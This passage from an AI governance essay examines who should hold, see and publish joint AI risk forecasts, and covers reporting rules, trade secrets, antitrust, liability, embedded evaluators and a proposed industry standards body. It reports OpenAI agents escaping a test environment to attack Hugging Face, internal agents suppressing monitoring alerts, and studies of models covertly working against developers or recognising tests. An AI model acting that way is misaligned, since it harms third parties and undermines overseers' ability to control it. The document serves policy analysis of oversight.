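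*The application of system dynamics modelling to environmental health decision-making and policy* reviews models in environmental health. In three of the studies it covers, participants needed to know both the subject and the modelling method to contribute meaningfully, and another study found that taking part required a lot of time. Pei and colleagues suggest using language models to turn participants' plain descriptions into a first draft of a model. In tests on two hypothetical problems, ChatGPT produced acceptable drafts after a few rounds of human correction. This could save time, but the tests did not examine whether parties with opposed interests would trust such a draft.

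In two studies in the environmental health review, people who used a model but hadn't been closely involved in building it struggled to understand and trust it. RAINS had an advantage here because many of the same scientists and negotiators worked with it for years and didn't have to repeat old arguments. As the model grew more complex, other negotiators had to rely on briefings from trusted people who understood it.

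## Who may hold, see and publish a joint forecast

Ownership of a forecast consists of five separate rights: to hold the inputs, change the model, see the result, publish it and act on it. An AI risk forecast could therefore have several owners, like the air-pollution model, which IIASA ran with data supplied by governments.

### One forecast under three owners

Suppose, with invented numbers, that public test results imply a 25% chance that some AI model will be able to break into well-defended hospital networks within a year. One developer also has test results for an unreleased model, and including them raises the forecast to 60%. The health ministry will replace vulnerable hospital systems if the forecast reaches 50%, so its decision depends on the developer's private results.

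| Right | Developer owns the forecast | Regulator owns it | Independent institute owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the inputs | Developer, for its own models only | Regulator, but only what developers send | Institute, but only public data and what developers lend it |
| Change the model | Developer | Regulator | Institute |
| See the result | Developer and anyone it tells | Regulator and perhaps its contractors | Institute, and often the developer before publication |
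| Publish the result | Developer | Regulator, within confidentiality law | Institute, after any redactions the developer can require |
| Act on the result | Developer, and the ministry if it finds out | Regulator and ministry | Developer and ministry, but not the institute |

If the developer owns the forecast, it can keep the 60% to itself, or choose slightly more optimistic assumptions and report 49%. If the regulator owns it, the developer can leave the new results out of what it sends, and the forecast stays at 25%. The regulator can also delay publishing a number that shows it was slow to prepare. If an independent institute owns it, the developer can refuse access, which again leaves the forecast at 25%, or grant access but redact the results. The institute might still publish the 60%, but the ministry couldn't check it and might hesitate to base spending on it.

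The developer controls the inputs, so it can block or weaken the forecast whichever of the three owns it. The early 2026 study of four companies' internal models was a version of the third arrangement. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

Even an authority that can legally demand the inputs may not get them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with the state, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI,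 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### What developers already have to report

Regulators would not start from nothing, because the largest developers already owe them several kinds of report.

| Rule | Main reports | Recipient | Forecast required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Safety framework; report on each of the most advanced models before launch; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | Yes, of when the company's models will pass its next risk tier |
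| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | No dated forecast |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar risk summaries; safety incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No dated forecast |

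Only the EU Code asks for dated estimates that a joint forecast could use directly. The incident reports could be just as useful, because they record outcomes that someone could use to score a forecast. But each authority receives only part of the record, and the public sees little of it. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that became public through an investigation.

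The Trump administration cancelled a requirement that developers share safety test results with the US federal government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

### Trade secrets and requests from the public

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. This duty extends to the contractors who help the AI Office build its private tests. The article doesn't forbid the Commission from publishing a forecast, but a forecast alone can reveal a secret.

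In the hospital example, anyone who knows that the public data imply 25% can work out how much the private results raised the forecast. A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, and 60% means odds of 3 to 2, so the private results multiplied the odds by 4.5. If only one developer supplied private results, its rivals would learn that it was probably close to a major advance.

Averaging hides each company's forecast only if enough companies contribute. If two companies each submit a forecast and the regulator publishes the mean, each can work out the other's. A company that submitted 20% and saw a mean of 35% would know that its rival had submitted 50%. With three companies, each learns only the average of the other two. A regulator could reveal less by publishing only whether the joint forecast had passed 50%, which is all the ministry needs for its decision.

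Who owns the forecast also affects whether the public can request it. EU law gives people a right to request documents that the Commission holds, but the Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and SB 53 exempts developers' risk summaries from California's public records law. These exemptions would probably cover most of a developer's inputs, but a forecast that combined several companies' data would be easier to release. Such laws generally don't cover industry associations and private institutes, so the public couldn't use them to request a forecast held only by one of those bodies.

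### Forecasts shared between rivals

EU and US competition law both prohibit agreements that restrict competition. Companies that exchange confidential plans can break these laws, because knowing each other's plans makes it easier to avoid competing. A developer's estimate of when it will have its next dangerous model is close to a release plan. Sending that estimate to the AI Office does not give it to a rival, but pooling estimates in a meeting of the companies might disclose it to rivals.

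Companies take a greater legal risk if they agree to act on the forecast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to "pace the frontier" together and has said this would require a narrow antitrust waiver from the US government. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

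Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits them to regular meetings on safety standards, and the Center for AI Safety suggests that this clause might work as the waiver Amodei wanted. That would be weak protection. The Accord is voluntary and Congress hasn't changed the law, so a private plaintiff could still sue.

An independent holder could reduce the legal risk by collecting each company's estimate separately and never showing it to the others. It would publish only a combined forecast, and each company would decide on its own how to respond. As the two-company example shows, this works only if the group is large enough.

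### When a forecast becomes evidence

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. His complaint cites as evidence against OpenAI its warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade and its assurances to the public that it tested its models in secure conditions.

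Bonta also cites two later disclosures by OpenAI. In October the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both came after the attack, so they are better evidence of a continuing danger than of what OpenAI foresaw in July. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. No court appears to have ruled on the claims.

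US courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, so a developer's written forecast of harm could well reach a jury. A plaintiff would find it harder to use an outside institute's forecast to prove how large the risk was, but could use it to show that the developer had been warned.

A well-known US test of negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million to prevent an escape that would cause $500 million of damage. If the developer had recorded a 2% chance of an escape, the expected loss would be $10 million, and skipping the precaution would look negligent. At 0.5%, the expected loss would be $2.5 million, and skipping it would look reasonable. California is suing under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws rather than for negligence, but the calculation shows why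 a company's lawyers might prefer that it record a low probability or not record one at all.

A court can use other evidence to infer what a company knew, so avoiding forecasts wouldn't protect the company in court. Bonta alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

Legislators could make the forecasts that developers file with a regulator inadmissible in suits for damages. US law has a similar rule for the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on aviation accidents. For AI, such a rule would remove one reason for developers to underestimate risk in their forecasts, but it would also deprive their victims of evidence. If the law excluded the forecast but not the test results behind it, victims would still have most of the evidence they needed.

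### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same day. Evaluators with such access could check the inputs to a forecast, and the developer would not have to give those inputs to a regulator or a rival.

OpenAI had already tried a limited version. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them, and the researchers' computers never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring system, and OpenAI says it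 has fixed them in its production safeguards. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains what each will examine.

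| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the monitoring of models | METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
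| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no fee; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

The access falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees,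 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Critics disagree about how much this matters. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation has the final say over much of it. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises are public. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the pledge, but welcomes the work because nobody forced the company to allow it. He is more doubtful about Goodfire's part because it resembles contract work for OpenAI.

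Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) identifies three problems with testing only the finished model shortly before release. Evaluators miss the risks from internal use, have trouble telling whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, and can't see the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

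A forecaster needs all three kinds of information, but the agreements limit what can be disclosed. Transluce may examine at least one internal-only model but may not publish any results about it, even though those results would be among the best evidence about the next public model. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not necessarily to any regulator. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

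Apollo Research and Transluce both negotiated the right to tell the public about limits on their work, which METR and Redwood lacked in the summer. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Apollo can explain publicly how the restrictions affected its work, and Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This partly restores Milgrom's condition that a regulator must be able to detect withholding. If OpenAI refuses to hand over a set of test results, a sceptical reader can at least ask why.

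None of the announced assessments covers OpenAI's own forecasts of future capabilities, but they could be extended to do so fairly easily. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer. A forecast such as "We do not expect a tier 3 cyber model before next summer" would be a suitable claim. An evaluator who could see recent test results and training plans could judge whether the company had good reason to believe it.

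### Bodies that could hold the forecast

The most ambitious candidate, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), did not appear to have launched by early December. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create it, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

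Nobody has announced who will govern SAFA. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the working group considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The group had not approached everyone on its list.

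Under the reported plan, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define what the companies' voluntary commitments require, accredit auditors, and set the criteria for which models need assessment. Its reported functions do not include forecasting, but the assessment criteria could give forecasters the common threshold that the EU Code lacks.

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests models. It could receive classified information about attackers, which an industry body probably could not. But people in the industry doubt that it has enough money or technical expertise, and some members of SAFA's working group want to add to its tests. CAISI also answers to a president who has dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes", so developers and the public might reasonably wonder whether it would publish an alarming forecast.

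Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. The Forum could collect its members' estimates, so no one would need to set up a new organisation, but no regulator shares control of it. In the same year, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of developers and outside evaluators to coordinate risk evaluations. The consortium would give evaluators a formal role in choosing the tests, but it would still need an agreement on who could publish the results.

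A threat fusion centre would suit another part of the forecast, the chance of misuse. The US has such centres for terrorism and crime, where police and other agencies pool what they know. An AI version could estimate that chance by combining developers' records with intelligence about attackers, but its secrecy would make it poorly suited to publishing the forecast.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public reporting site for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. Companies voluntarily answer a common questionnaire about how they manage AI risks, and readers can compare their answers. The answers describe practices and contain no joint forecast. The site shows that companies will publish material alongside each other's when it reveals little about their next models.

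### The case for and against industry control

Developers have the best access to the inputs, can act quickly and have the money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the Google DeepMind co-founder who proposed a body like SAFA in July, argued that most of the funding would have to come from industry to attract skilled staff and pay for large-scale testing. CAISI's limited resources support his argument.

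The pace of AI development can also be a reason for outside control. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that new generations of models arrive within weeks of each other, and that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law". If a forecast showed that the next model was dangerous, its developer would have only a few weeks to decide whether to act on it, just when delay would be most expensive.

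The three companies modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises US brokers. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves most of its rules. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but dropped the idea when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without that oversight, SAFA would give industry control, as FINRA does, but no government agency would limit that control. Nobody has said what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules.

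Industry funding can also influence evaluators who don't take orders from companies. In *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, claims that many safety groups privately agreed with an open letter attacking Anthropic but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed it. Outsiders can't verify this, and Hendrycks signed the letter himself. But the same fear could make an evaluator reluctant to publish a forecast of high risk, even with full editorial control. Unlike IIASA, which had funders in both East and West, SAFA would depend mainly on companies with similar interests in the result.

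Competitors worry about who will write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, without control by any public or private body. According to 李, public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped stall the White House's earlier plan for a joint public and private regulator.

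Under Zuckerberg's alternative, each company would forecast its own risks, and nobody could estimate the total. His concern about outside control applies more strongly to SAFA. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably escape the first assessments but could become subject to SAFA's standards once their models were capable enough. They might then have to meet thresholds that their competitors had chosen. Excluding them would also make the forecast less accurate, because any of them could produce a dangerous model.

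Governments could leave the forecasting to industry and keep the right to act on the forecasts. A report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended in November that the state have independent monitors inside AI companies and the power to order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with legislators on the recommendations in January. If the monitors reported to the state, they could give it a developer's private results before it had to decide on a shutdown, and the developer would no longer choose which results the state saw.
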